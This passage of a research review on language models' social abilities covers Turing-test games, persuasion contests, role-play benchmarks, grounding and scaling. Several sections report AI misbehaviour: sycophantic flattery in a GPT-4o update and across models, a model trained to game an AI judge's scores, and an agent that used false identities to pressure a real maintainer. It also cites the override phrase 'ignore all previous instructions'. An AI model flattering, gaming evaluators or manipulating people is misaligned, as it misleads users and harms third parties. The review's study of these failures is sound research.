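| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
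| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be human more often than the actual humans were. A later repeat with 205 people used longer games, and GPT-5's lead over the humans was barely statistically significant.

The interrogators mostly tested the witnesses socially. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and asked about subjects such as opinions, feelings and humour in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, perhaps because the models' training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions".

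Some of those who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it was unpleasant. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." At least some people now expect a machine to be too polite to pass for a person.

Passing this test rules out the kind of social ineptitude that a stranger would notice within 15 minutes. It is weaker evidence that the model understood the interrogator, because a shy teenager who sends short, vague replies can get through five minutes without understanding much. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks such as slang can't be the whole explanation, since a model has to seem more human than a real person in half its games. But the real people were at a disadvantage because nobody had told them which sort of person interrogators find convincing. Jones and Bergen accept that these participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if asked to play the same character.

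Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama lost nearly two-thirds of their games, although they knew the goal and had presumably read millions of messages by young people. They could write like a convincing human but didn't work out for themselves that they should. GPT-4o had similar trouble with irony, which mostly went away when it was told to look for implied meaning.

Whether the models were indistinguishable from people depends on the judge. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and had it pick the one with the human witness in each pair. The original interrogators had been right on 55 per cent of these pairs, while GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right on 89 per cent. The models had therefore left traces in their writing that people didn't notice.

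### Persuading people

Persuasion should depend more on understanding someone than passing as human does, because it requires changing what they think rather than fitting their idea of a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled persuaders who stood to win up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human.

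The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers in a tournament for online workers, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the issues themselves and researched them for about eight hours beforehand.

| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
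| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | about 12.9 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed somebody's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point. The average shift they produced rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could be due to chance, and the AI stayed about four points ahead.

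The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, that number explained 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were.

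So the AI seems to have beaten the debaters mainly by saying more, which is not a social skill. It was still as persuasive as coached champions when it could say no more than they did, so it can't have been bad at this kind of conversation. But the task may not reward reading people very much. In most of the human conversations, the persuader relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening more than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

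A final experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6p on average and Claude by 21.3p. People also rated Claude as more empathetic, as readers did in other studies where they didn't know an AI had written the replies. But the researchers didn't limit Claude's length or speed in this experiment, so the amount it wrote may explain this result too.

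These effects mostly wore off. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be chance. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. All the persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a trusted friend might do much better.

The study also shows that being skilled at persuasion is different from treating people well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up, so nothing in the conversation would have taught a persuader to be honest.

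### Simulated social tasks

In 2023 Xuhui Zhou and colleagues built SOTOPIA, a set of role-plays in which two characters each have a private goal. One character might want to sell a friend a chair for a good price without harming the friendship, while the friend wants it cheaply. A model plays one of the characters, and the researchers score the conversation on seven counts, including whether the character achieved its goal, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 achieved its goals less often than people did. It also used well over twice as many words per turn.

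Human judges are expensive, so GPT-4 did much of the scoring. It agreed with them fairly well about whether a character had achieved its goal, but less well about whether the character had kept its secrets or followed social rules. Relying on GPT-4's scores is riskier when developers also use them to train a model. In 2024 Ruiyi Wang and colleagues trained a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. GPT-4 then rated the small model's performance close to its own, while human judges were less impressed. The training had apparently taught the model partly how to get high scores from GPT-4.

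Hager and colleagues found another reason for caution about model judges. When the AI witness had no persona, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right conversation 96 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 per cent. When the witness played the slangy introvert, their accuracy fell to 59 and 58 per cent. Human interrogators' accuracy also fell, from 69 to 40 per cent. Judging who is human is a different task from judging who behaved well, but a judge that can be fooled by slang may also give too much credit for sympathetic phrases.

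The partner in these simulations is often also a model, which may make the task easier. For example, a model playing a hurt person may explain the hurt at length, when a real person may go quiet. In some simulations, one model writes both characters' lines and so has access to both characters' secrets. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2024 that characters reach their goals much more often in these conversations than when two models each have access only to their own character's side.

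Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories for *SOCIALEVAL*. The endings are fixed, so no judge is needed. In one story, a boy is trying to escape bullying. The model plays him and chooses his next line at each turning point, for instance to confront the bully or go to a teacher. A typical story has about nine possible plots, and only one or two end in success. In a separate set of questions, the model has to identify which of several lines shows a particular skill, such as persuasion.

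The best models, which dated from early 2025 or before, were almost as good as graduate students at recognising the skills, trailing them by 3 points in Chinese and 5 in English. When the models had to reach the character's goal, they trailed by 24 points in Chinese and 17 in English. They tended to pick kind and positive lines even when these led to failure.

This looks like good evidence that models are better at recognising social skill than at using it, though only 20 students took the test, with 14 stories each, and the screenwriters decided which choices succeed. If a writer thinks that standing up to a bully works and being nice to him doesn't, a model that chooses to be nice will fail, even if that would work in real life.

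### Checking that they have understood

A role-play specifies what the model's character wants. Real users often don't say what they want, or say it badly, so the assistant has to find out. Linguists use "common ground" for what two people in a conversation both know and take for granted, and "grounding" for building it. People do this by asking what somebody meant, asking for more detail, or just saying "I see".

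In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often models do the same. They took 300 conversations between people, 100 each from emotional support, English lessons and requests for charitable donations. At each point where the supporter, teacher or fundraiser had replied, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the reply instead. GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5 per cent less likely to do any of this than the people had been.

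In one lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, which is like being the president or mayor. The human teacher asks whether she means something like a head girl. GPT-3.5 congratulates her and tells her being the leader is a big responsibility. Its reply is friendly, but only the teacher finds out what the student meant.

The size of the gap depends on what you count. In the emotional support conversations, 28 per cent of the human supporters' messages asked a follow-up question, compared with 11 per cent of GPT-3.5's. In the English lessons there was no real difference. Human supporters asked for clarification in only 3 per cent of their emotional support messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. Shaikh and colleagues counted an acknowledgement such as "I see" only if it was the whole message, so a chatbot that writes a paragraph every time will hardly ever send one that counts.

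When instructed to ask questions, GPT-3.5 included a follow-up question in 42 per cent of its emotional support replies, 1.5 times the rate for people, but it could not tell when a question was needed. An assistant that asked several questions before a simple unit conversion would be as annoying as one that never asked any.

In 2025, Shaikh and several researchers at Microsoft studied logs of real conversations with assistants, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistants were three times less likely than people helping other people to ask for clarification, and 16 times less likely to ask a follow-up question. Conversations where understanding failed early were more likely to break down later.

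Models also seem to have trouble recovering from a misunderstanding. The same year, Philippe Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, in which the user revealed a request bit by bit instead of all at once. Performance fell by 39 per cent on average. The models tended to guess the missing details, write a full answer too soon, and then rely too heavily on it when more information arrived. The tasks were things like programming and arithmetic, but the same habit could do harm in personal matters. Suppose a woman asks for a funny speech for her father's retirement party and mentions two messages later that his firm forced him out. A model that only makes small edits to its first draft may leave in the jokes about how glad he must be to go.

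All of these studies used models from early 2025 or before, and newer assistants may ask more and better questions. Poor social understanding isn't necessarily the cause. Shaikh and colleagues found that training on people's preferences between answers made some of the models do less grounding, possibly because people comparing two replies prefer the one that looks finished.

### Flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and three days later OpenAI began withdrawing it. The company said the update had aimed to please users, including by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

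According to OpenAI, one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery. A few of its testers had said before release that the model felt slightly off. But users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before releasing it.

Flattery takes some social skill, because the flatterer has to work out what the other person hopes to hear. A model that praises everything needs very little of that skill, and GPT-4o's flattery was so crude that users mocked it. More skilful flattery would have been harder to notice, so users might not have complained.

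In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues published evidence that the problem went well beyond one update. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had ruled against the writer, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

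They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering version of a chatbot. Those who used the flattering version were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Some described it as fair and objective.

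The experiments measured people's stated intentions straight after the chat, not whether they later apologised. Friends also tend to take our side, and it would be strange if they judged every complaint impartially. But a friend may know the person we are complaining about, and will perhaps hear their version later. The chatbot hears only one side, and its flattery is partly unfair to someone who isn't in the conversation.

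Flattery also makes user satisfaction a poor measure of social conduct. A company that looked only at ratings and return visits would conclude that the flattering chatbot had better social skills.

### Three kinds of failure

In the earlier example, a man's colleague tells him, "Don't worry about the report, I'll do it myself." Suppose he shows her message to an assistant and asks for help with a reply.

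When a man asks an assistant to help him reply to a woman's message, the assistant might draft "Great, thanks!" because it took her words literally and missed that she may be annoyed. Or it might be able to say, if asked, that she sounds annoyed, but still draft "Great, thanks!" because he wanted a short reply. Or it might notice both her annoyance and his wish to be blameless, and tell him that she is overreacting.

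The best evidence that models fail to notice things comes from written tests, where Claude and GPT-5.5 did not treat bowing at 180 degrees to a new acquaintance as very odd. Clear cases are harder to find in conversation, because a transcript shows what a model said but not what it noticed. For example, when GPT-3.5 congratulated the class leader, it may have missed that "leader" was unclear, or noticed and answered anyway.

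Asking a model afterwards whether it noticed something may draw its attention to what it had overlooked. A better test is whether a general instruction, such as the account of Grice's theory, improves its behaviour without giving it any information about the particular case. The Turing test persona doesn't quite meet this standard, because it specified what sort of person the models should be. The prompt to ask more questions comes closer, although it made GPT-3.5 ask too many. In Hota and Jokinen's experiments, instructions about implied requests also improved the replies. Together with *SOCIALEVAL* and SocialArena, in both of which models' conduct lags behind their understanding, these results are fairly good evidence that models often notice more than they act on.

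Sycophancy is the main evidence that models also use what they notice for the wrong purpose. It could in principle come from misreading a quarrel, since a model given only one side may reasonably conclude that the user was right. In related work, Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models the same conflict from each side. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they weren't in the wrong. The verdict depended on who was asking, so misreading the quarrel can't be the whole explanation.

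The same kind of failure can target someone other than the user. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent it was testing had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer. The agent was using social means against a person, which is not a sign of social ineptitude.

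## Do more capable models understand people better?

In people, intelligence is only weakly linked to the ability to read emotions (a correlation of about .19), but the link could be stronger or weaker in language models. Measuring it requires scores from many models on tests of both general capability and social understanding. Studies report anything from almost no link to a nearly perfect one. Much of the disagreement arises because they tested different social abilities and included different models.

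### One number for general capability

A language model usually has scores on a dozen or more general tests, covering things like exam questions, mathematics, programming and common sense. Researchers often use principal component analysis to combine them into one number. The first principal component is a weighted sum:

PC1 = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

Each *z* is the model's score on one test, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The weights *w*, whose squares add up to 1, spread the models' combined scores as widely as possible.

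PC1 weights two positively correlated tests equally. If the tests correlate at .8, it captures (1 + .8)/2, or 90 per cent, of the variation in the two sets of scores, so it is a good summary. If they don't correlate at all, it captures only half.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found that the first principal component (PC1) captured 62 per cent of the variation in 35 models' scores on 14 general tests. We would expect about that figure if every test correlated with every other at about .6. They cite earlier work by Ilić and Gignac and by Burnell and colleagues, which also found that a few dimensions account for most of the differences between models. As with the general factor in human intelligence, this pattern doesn't prove that one underlying ability is responsible, because a developer with more computing power and cleaner data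 will tend to raise most scores at once.

The square of the correlation, *r*², is the usual measure of how well one variable predicts another. It is the share of the variation in one variable that a straight line based on the other accounts for. The human correlation of .19 gives an *r*² of about .04, so intelligence scores account for about 4 per cent of the variation in emotion-reading scores. This doesn't imply that one causes the other.

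### EQ-Bench and SESI

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) tests models with 60 questions about tense conversations written by GPT-4. In one, Cecilia tells a critic called Brandon that his words can shatter lives, and he replies that art is not for the faint-hearted. The model has to rate from 0 to 10 how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon would feel. The benchmark rescales these ratings to add up to 10, then deducts a point for each point of difference from the answer key. Random ratings score about zero on average.

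EQ-Bench scores correlated at .97 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test of exam-style questions. Paech concluded that emotional understanding could serve as a proxy for a model's "broad intelligence".

A few months later, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*. They built a test called SESI from requests for advice on a Reddit forum about relationships. In one, a roommate's boyfriend has been staying for over a month and going through the poster's belongings. The question is how she should deal with this, and the right answer is to check the lease, involve the landlord if necessary and ask for a lock on her door. One wrong option, that she may feel violated, is accurate but doesn't answer the question. Models' scores on SESI and MMLU correlated at only .53, and Xu and colleagues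 concluded that social intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence in models.

The EQ-Bench and SESI results can both be right, because the tests measure different things. EQ-Bench tests whether a model can tell what somebody in a written dialogue feels, which is close to reading comprehension, while three of the five abilities in SESI concern what to say or do. In humans, intelligence likewise correlates more strongly with understanding emotions than with managing them.

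Models also make errors on SESI that more knowledge may not correct. Xu and colleagues examined a sample of each model's errors and found that the most common cause was what they called superficial friendliness. For example, models recommended tolerance towards people who had caused harm, however serious it was. All six models that the researchers tested with different personalities scored higher when told to be disagreeable than when told to be agreeable.

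The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A correlation of .53 is still much higher than the human figure, and it depends heavily on four versions of davinci, an older OpenAI model. One scored 0.4 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to answer in the required form. Without those four, the published scores correlate with MMLU at about .85, although only eight models remain.

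Across the ten models tested on both EQ-Bench and SESI, scores on the two tests correlate at about .75. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model are the top three on both, but among the other seven models, the two sets of scores are almost unrelated.

Neither answer key is very reliable. GPT-3.5 wrote SESI's correct answers by summarising popular comments, and then scored highest on the test, slightly ahead of GPT-4. Paech wrote EQ-Bench's key himself and had no human scores to compare it with. He also considered agreement with general tests a sign of a good benchmark. An earlier test, SECEU, has a similar format, but its key is based on ordinary people's average answers. Its scores correlate with EQ-Bench's at only about .2 to .3 across nine models. Curie, a small, early OpenAI model, scored almost as high on SECEU as GPT-3.5, which Paech took as a sign that SECEU was flawed. He may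 well be right, but if we reject tests on which weak models do well, the remaining tests will show that weak models do badly.

### Predicting opinions, choices and lives

Ziems and colleagues measured simulation fidelity, which is how closely a model's predictions match the answers or choices that real people gave. They used three sources of data:

- The World Values Survey, from which a model had to predict how opinions are distributed among, say, young rural women in Bangladesh.
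- Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments, in which it had to predict a participant's next choice.
- Americans' Changing Lives, a study that has interviewed the same people since 1986. The model saw a person's earlier answers and had to predict their answer in 2019.

They began with 85 small models that shared a design and a body of web text but differed in size and in compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The largest compute budget was 100 times the smallest. They then fitted the line

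log *L* = *α* + *β* log *C*

where *L* is a model's prediction error, *C* is its compute and *β* is negative if the error falls. On this line, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 10 to the power *β*.

The fit was close for all three tasks, with an *r*² of .97 for choices in experiments, .88 for life outcomes and .85 for opinions. These figures measure how closely the models follow the line, not how steep it is, so performance could improve predictably but too slowly to be useful. The close fit is still good evidence that models get better at predicting people with scale. Nobody had trained these models for the three tasks, and the models were built in the same way, so differences between developers can't explain the result.

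To study more capable systems, Ziems and colleagues tested 35 base models with up to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They chose base models because post-training tends to make a model's answers less varied than people's. This time they measured the share of variation in prediction error that PC1 explained.

| What the models predicted | Variation explained by general capability |
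|---|---|
| Opinions in Canada | 60% |
| Opinions in Myanmar | 8% |
| Opinions in Pakistan | 6% |
| Choices in the experiment with the closest link | 72% |
| Choices in the median experiment | 25% |
| Choices in the experiment with the weakest link | 2% |

A model's general capability is a good guide to how well it predicts Canadians' opinions but a very poor guide to how well it predicts Pakistanis'. The amount of relevant text probably accounts for much of this difference. In a sample of one billion word fragments from the web, the names of ten large Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, compared with 3,627 for Pakistan and 761 for Myanmar. Across regions, these counts correlated at .7 with how much of the variation in models' accuracy general capability explained. A model that learns more from its training text will learn more about Canadians, but the text may contain too little about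 people in Myanmar for that to help much.

The kind of capability also mattered. Scores on two tests of common sense correlated with accuracy on Canadian opinion at .78 and .73, while scores on a programming test correlated at only .38. Knowing what people usually do and expect seems to help more with predicting them than knowing how to code does.

Ziems and colleagues also report that general capability explained 60 per cent of the variation in how well models predicted life outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because no individual test correlated with performance on that task at more than .43. If all the figures come from the same models, a component that captures 62 per cent of the variation in the tests can explain at most .43² / .62, or about 30 per cent, of the variation in that performance. General capability may therefore predict performance on this task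 much less well than reported.

### The experiments that may not improve

Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve performance on at least a third of the Psych-101 tasks. In one, prediction error didn't fall as compute increased. In seven others, lower error barely translated into more correct predictions. Those seven include experiments on risky gambles, patience, and applying what was learned in one task to another.

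The researchers also trained models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters directly on the experiments, in case larger models had the ability but weren't using it. Of the five tasks with the weakest scaling, only one improved reliably with size. Two tasks that had scaled well before scaled well again, so the training seems to have worked.

That makes it likely that something about these tasks limits the models, at least at these sizes. But part of the limit may be that people are inconsistent. A man who refuses a gamble on Monday may accept it on Thursday, and however well a model understood him, it couldn't predict both choices every time. Without knowing how well the best possible predictor would do, we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the models.

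Many of these tasks also have little to do with social understanding in the ordinary sense. In a typical one, a participant repeatedly presses T, Y, P or Z, gets a different number of points each time and tries to win as many as possible. The model has to guess the next key, which requires some idea of how people learn and explore but doesn't require recognizing hurt, embarrassment or hints.

### Why the Myanmar forecast is fragile

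For opinions, Ziems and colleagues measured error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the real distribution of answers *p* with the model's prediction *q*:

KL = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

The divergence is zero when a model's predictions match people's answers exactly. If people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question and a model predicts that 80 per cent will say yes, the divergence is 0.22, using natural logarithms. If it predicts 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.51. The lowest average divergence that any of the 35 models achieved was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar, so even the best model's predictions for Myanmar were far from people's answers.

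Among the small models, the slope for Myanmar was −0.25. Ziems and colleagues calculated from this how much more compute would bring the divergence close to zero:

10^(0.48 / 0.25) = 10^1.92 ≈ 83

Eighty-three times more compute is a lot, but a large developer could probably manage it within a few years. The calculation assumes, however, that each tenfold increase in compute subtracts 0.25 from the divergence. Their own scaling law relates the logarithm of the error to the logarithm of compute. On that law, a slope of −0.25 means that each tenfold increase multiplies the divergence by 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56. The divergence after 83 times more compute would then be

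0.48 × 83^(−0.25) ≈ 0.16

which is a large improvement but still well above zero. Getting down to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times more compute, and the line never reaches zero at all.

The forecast also takes its slope from small models trained on the same web text, but its starting point of 0.48 from the best of 35 larger models that various companies trained on different data. Several of these larger models had already used thousands of times more compute than the largest of the small ones. If the best of them is still 0.48 away from the real answers, it seems optimistic to expect another 83-fold increase in compute to remove nearly all the remaining error. Ziems and colleagues do say that their extrapolations are rough estimates of magnitude, not precise forecasts.

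Their forecast for life outcomes is less hopeful. The best of the 35 models predicted 65 per cent of the 2019 answers correctly. The researchers estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 per cent however large the models became.

*SimBench* (2025) broadly agrees that larger models predict groups of people better. It compared 45 models on 20 datasets and found that performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. Models that simulated people well also tended to be good at reasoning that requires a lot of knowledge. Even the best models had limited ability, though, and models were worse at simulating specific demographic groups than the general population. According to Ziems and colleagues, the gains in that study also diminished among the larger models.

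### Is social intelligence "largely orthogonal" to problem solving?

In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people judge what a model would say to somebody, which multiple-choice tests and predictions of survey answers leave out. In one scenario, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet for coffee. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie is working weekends in a department that is losing staff. Two models each play Alex. Each model writes out what the characters think and feel, then replies to Jamie, and at least three annotators decide which model did better. Fifteen models competed in pairs, and 17,676 votes determined their ratings.

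GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest. Wang and colleagues noticed that some models did much worse than models that match them on science, coding and agentic tests. They concluded that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities". "Orthogonal" would normally mean that the two are uncorrelated.

The evidence for this claim is two pairs of models, without a correlation across all the models. Qwen3.5-397B fell well behind Qwen3-Max, and GLM-5 fell well behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such pairs are expected even when two abilities are closely related. If general and social scores correlated at .8, two models with identical general scores would still differ socially by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on average. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so finding two with a large gap is weak evidence.

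The three lowest-ranked models were all relatively small, which would be surprising if social intelligence had almost nothing to do with general capability. The two examples show that strong problem-solving doesn't guarantee a matching social score, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the two abilities are almost unrelated.

The question is hard to answer partly because social understanding may not be a single ability. Wang and colleagues found that models ranked fairly consistently within romantic scenarios and within conflicts, but the two rankings differed considerably. In people, too, scores on different tests of social ability correlate only moderately. A model's average score across all these situations may hide that it is good at comforting a partner but bad at ending a quarrel.

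Recent models are also poor judges of which of two social replies people prefer. On 152 comparisons, individual human annotators agreed with an expert consensus 84 per cent of the time. With four possible verdicts, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max each agreed with it between 43 and 45 per cent of the time. These models are highly capable, so general capability evidently isn't enough to reproduce people's preferences.

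### Understanding an audience and persuading it

Another way to separate the parts of social understanding is to test several of them on the same material. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a mark to anyone who changes their mind. In the test of social cognition, a model reads the original post and one reply, and must predict what the original poster will believe, feel and intend afterwards. In the test of social behaviour, it reads two replies and must pick the one that changed the poster's mind.

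The table shows the accuracy of some of these models with reasoning switched off where they had that option.

| Model | Picks the persuasive reply | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 60.5% | 50.0% | 20.5% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.0% | 60.0% | 25.8% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 4B | 64.0% | 66.0% | 25.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 397B | 76.0% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 69.8% |
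| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 62.0% | 80.0% | 39.8% | 75.0% |
| *Guessing* | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Within the Gemma and Qwen families, the largest model beat the smallest on every measure. But DeepSeek's newest model, V4-Pro, was worse than its predecessor at picking the persuasive reply, though it was better at predicting people's reactions. Zamani and colleagues think V4-Pro may have a specific weakness in comparing arguments. The drop could also be due to chance, because with only 200 discussions each score has a margin of error of about six or seven points.

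Across all 15 model settings in the study, accuracy on beliefs and accuracy at picking the persuasive reply correlate at about .55, so models that are better at one tend to be better at the other, with plenty of exceptions. But the "behaviour" measured here is still answering a question about other people's messages. The successful replies were also 56 per cent longer on average, so a model could use length as a clue without any insight into the person. When the researchers removed the discussions with the most extreme differences in length, accuracy fell modestly and the ranking stayed much the same.

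The human comparison is too small to be much use. Three computer science students answered only 20 of the questions about persuasive replies, and their scores ranged from 40 to 75 per cent.

Judging persuasion is also different from persuading. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found sharply diminishing gains in persuasiveness as models got larger. We might expect this if persuading a stranger in writing mostly requires a clear, relevant message, because extra capability would add less once a model could write one reliably. The later contest between AI and champion debaters partly fits this explanation, since the AI lost its lead when it could write no more than they did.

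Diminishing returns in persuasion don't necessarily mean diminishing returns in understanding. A larger model might understand its reader better and still have little effect, because most people don't change their political opinions after reading a few paragraphs.

### What else could produce these correlations

Test format is an obvious confound. A model that can't follow instructions or use a multiple-choice format will fail tests of both algebra and empathy, which makes the two look related even if the abilities aren't. The davinci model that scored 0.4 per cent on SESI is an extreme case. Paech had to simplify the EQ-Bench instructions before two of the oldest models gave enough usable answers to be scored. Format problems probably inflated some early correlations, but they should matter less now that nearly all leading models can follow a format.

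Differences between developers could also explain why the scores rise together. A company with more money can buy more computing power, better data and more careful post-training. Each of these may improve different skills, so the company's models will score higher on all of them even if the skills don't depend on one another. Models from the same family also share much of their data and design, so 35 models from a handful of families provide less independent evidence than 35 unrelated models would. The 85 small models avoid this problem, which makes them more convincing than most of the other evidence. But they can only show that more compute improves both kinds of score, not that making a model better at mathematics would make it better with people.

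Testing only a narrow range of models can hide a real link between capability and social understanding. Height helps in basketball, but it is a much weaker guide to who plays best among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Across sixteen models with MMLU scores from 27 to 86 per cent, the correlation between MMLU and EQ-Bench scores is .97. Among the eight that scored between 59 and 71 per cent on MMLU, it drops to about .7. The leading models of 2026 score close together on general tests, so studies of only those models, such as *NICE* with its five, provide little evidence about whether capability and social understanding rise together. SoMBench tested a wider range, and a small model came last, as one would expect.

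A link between general capability and social understanding is also hard to detect when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. In SimpleToM, the models almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, so their scores on that question could hardly correlate with anything. Their scores for predicting what she would do next varied much more but didn't follow general capability. GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview, a weaker model that OpenAI had released about a year earlier.

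## What changes in training do to social understanding and conduct

GPT-5 and o1-preview differ in too many ways for us to know why the older model was better at predicting what Mary would do. Researchers can better isolate causes by comparing versions of one model that differ only in a single stage of training, or only in whether the model reasons before it answers. These comparisons suggest that much social understanding comes from learning to predict text, before the model is trained as an assistant. Later training can add to that understanding, but it can also change the model's conduct in ways its developers didn't intend.

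### From base model to assistant

Two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other could reply, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?"

Both replies mean yes, so an explanation that gives only that meaning misses the difference between them. The first candidly admits a small failing, which suits someone who wants to be open. In the second, she jokes about her own habits and assumes that the two of them are on joking terms.

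This item comes from ALTPRAG, a test that Yu, Zeng and colleagues presented in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025). A model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why she might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote 1,298 items with reference explanations, and the researchers kept the 650 that three of them independently approved. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's explanations with the references and scored them out of ten.

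The test covered 22 models. Eighteen were versions of six open models, each tested at three stages: before any further training, after training on example conversations, and after additional training on preferences between answers. The other four were base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and models that had been through all three stages generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared the stages directly by choosing the better of two explanations. The table shows how often it chose the explanation from the later stage.

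| Model | Examples beat base | Preferences beat examples |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72% | 77% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43% | 92% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% |

With one exception, each stage improved on the one before. But both later stages also teach a model to answer questions in clear, orderly paragraphs, while a base model needs a specially worded prompt to answer like an assistant. Since one OpenAI model wrote the references and another did the marking, explanations that read like a chatbot's may have had an advantage. On a sample, GPT-4.1's scores correlated with trained annotators' scores at .65 to .85. That is reassuring, but people may also prefer better-written explanations. The Allen Institute for AI did all the post-training, so another developer's methods might have different effects.

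The result for base models is better supported, because Yu and colleagues also checked it with a test that needs no judge. They reran the yes-or-no questions that Ruis and colleagues used in 2023, such as the one about fingerprints and gloves. GPT-3, from 2020, scored 57.7 per cent in the original study. The base version of OLMo-2 7B, which is 25 times smaller, scored 71.7 per cent, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 75.5 per cent.

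So the earlier finding that base models barely grasp implied meaning seems to apply only to the base models of the time. This conclusion is tentative because the questions had been public for about five years, and because developers now often mix questions and answers into the later part of base training, which gives newer models practice that GPT-3 may not have had.

Model size also helped. When GPT-4.1 compared explanations from the two Llama base models, which were trained on the same text, it picked the larger model's 66 per cent of the time. The amount of training text may matter too. Alibaba trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about nine times as much text as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and the Qwen3 model scored slightly higher. But the two models come from different developers, so other differences in their data could explain the result.

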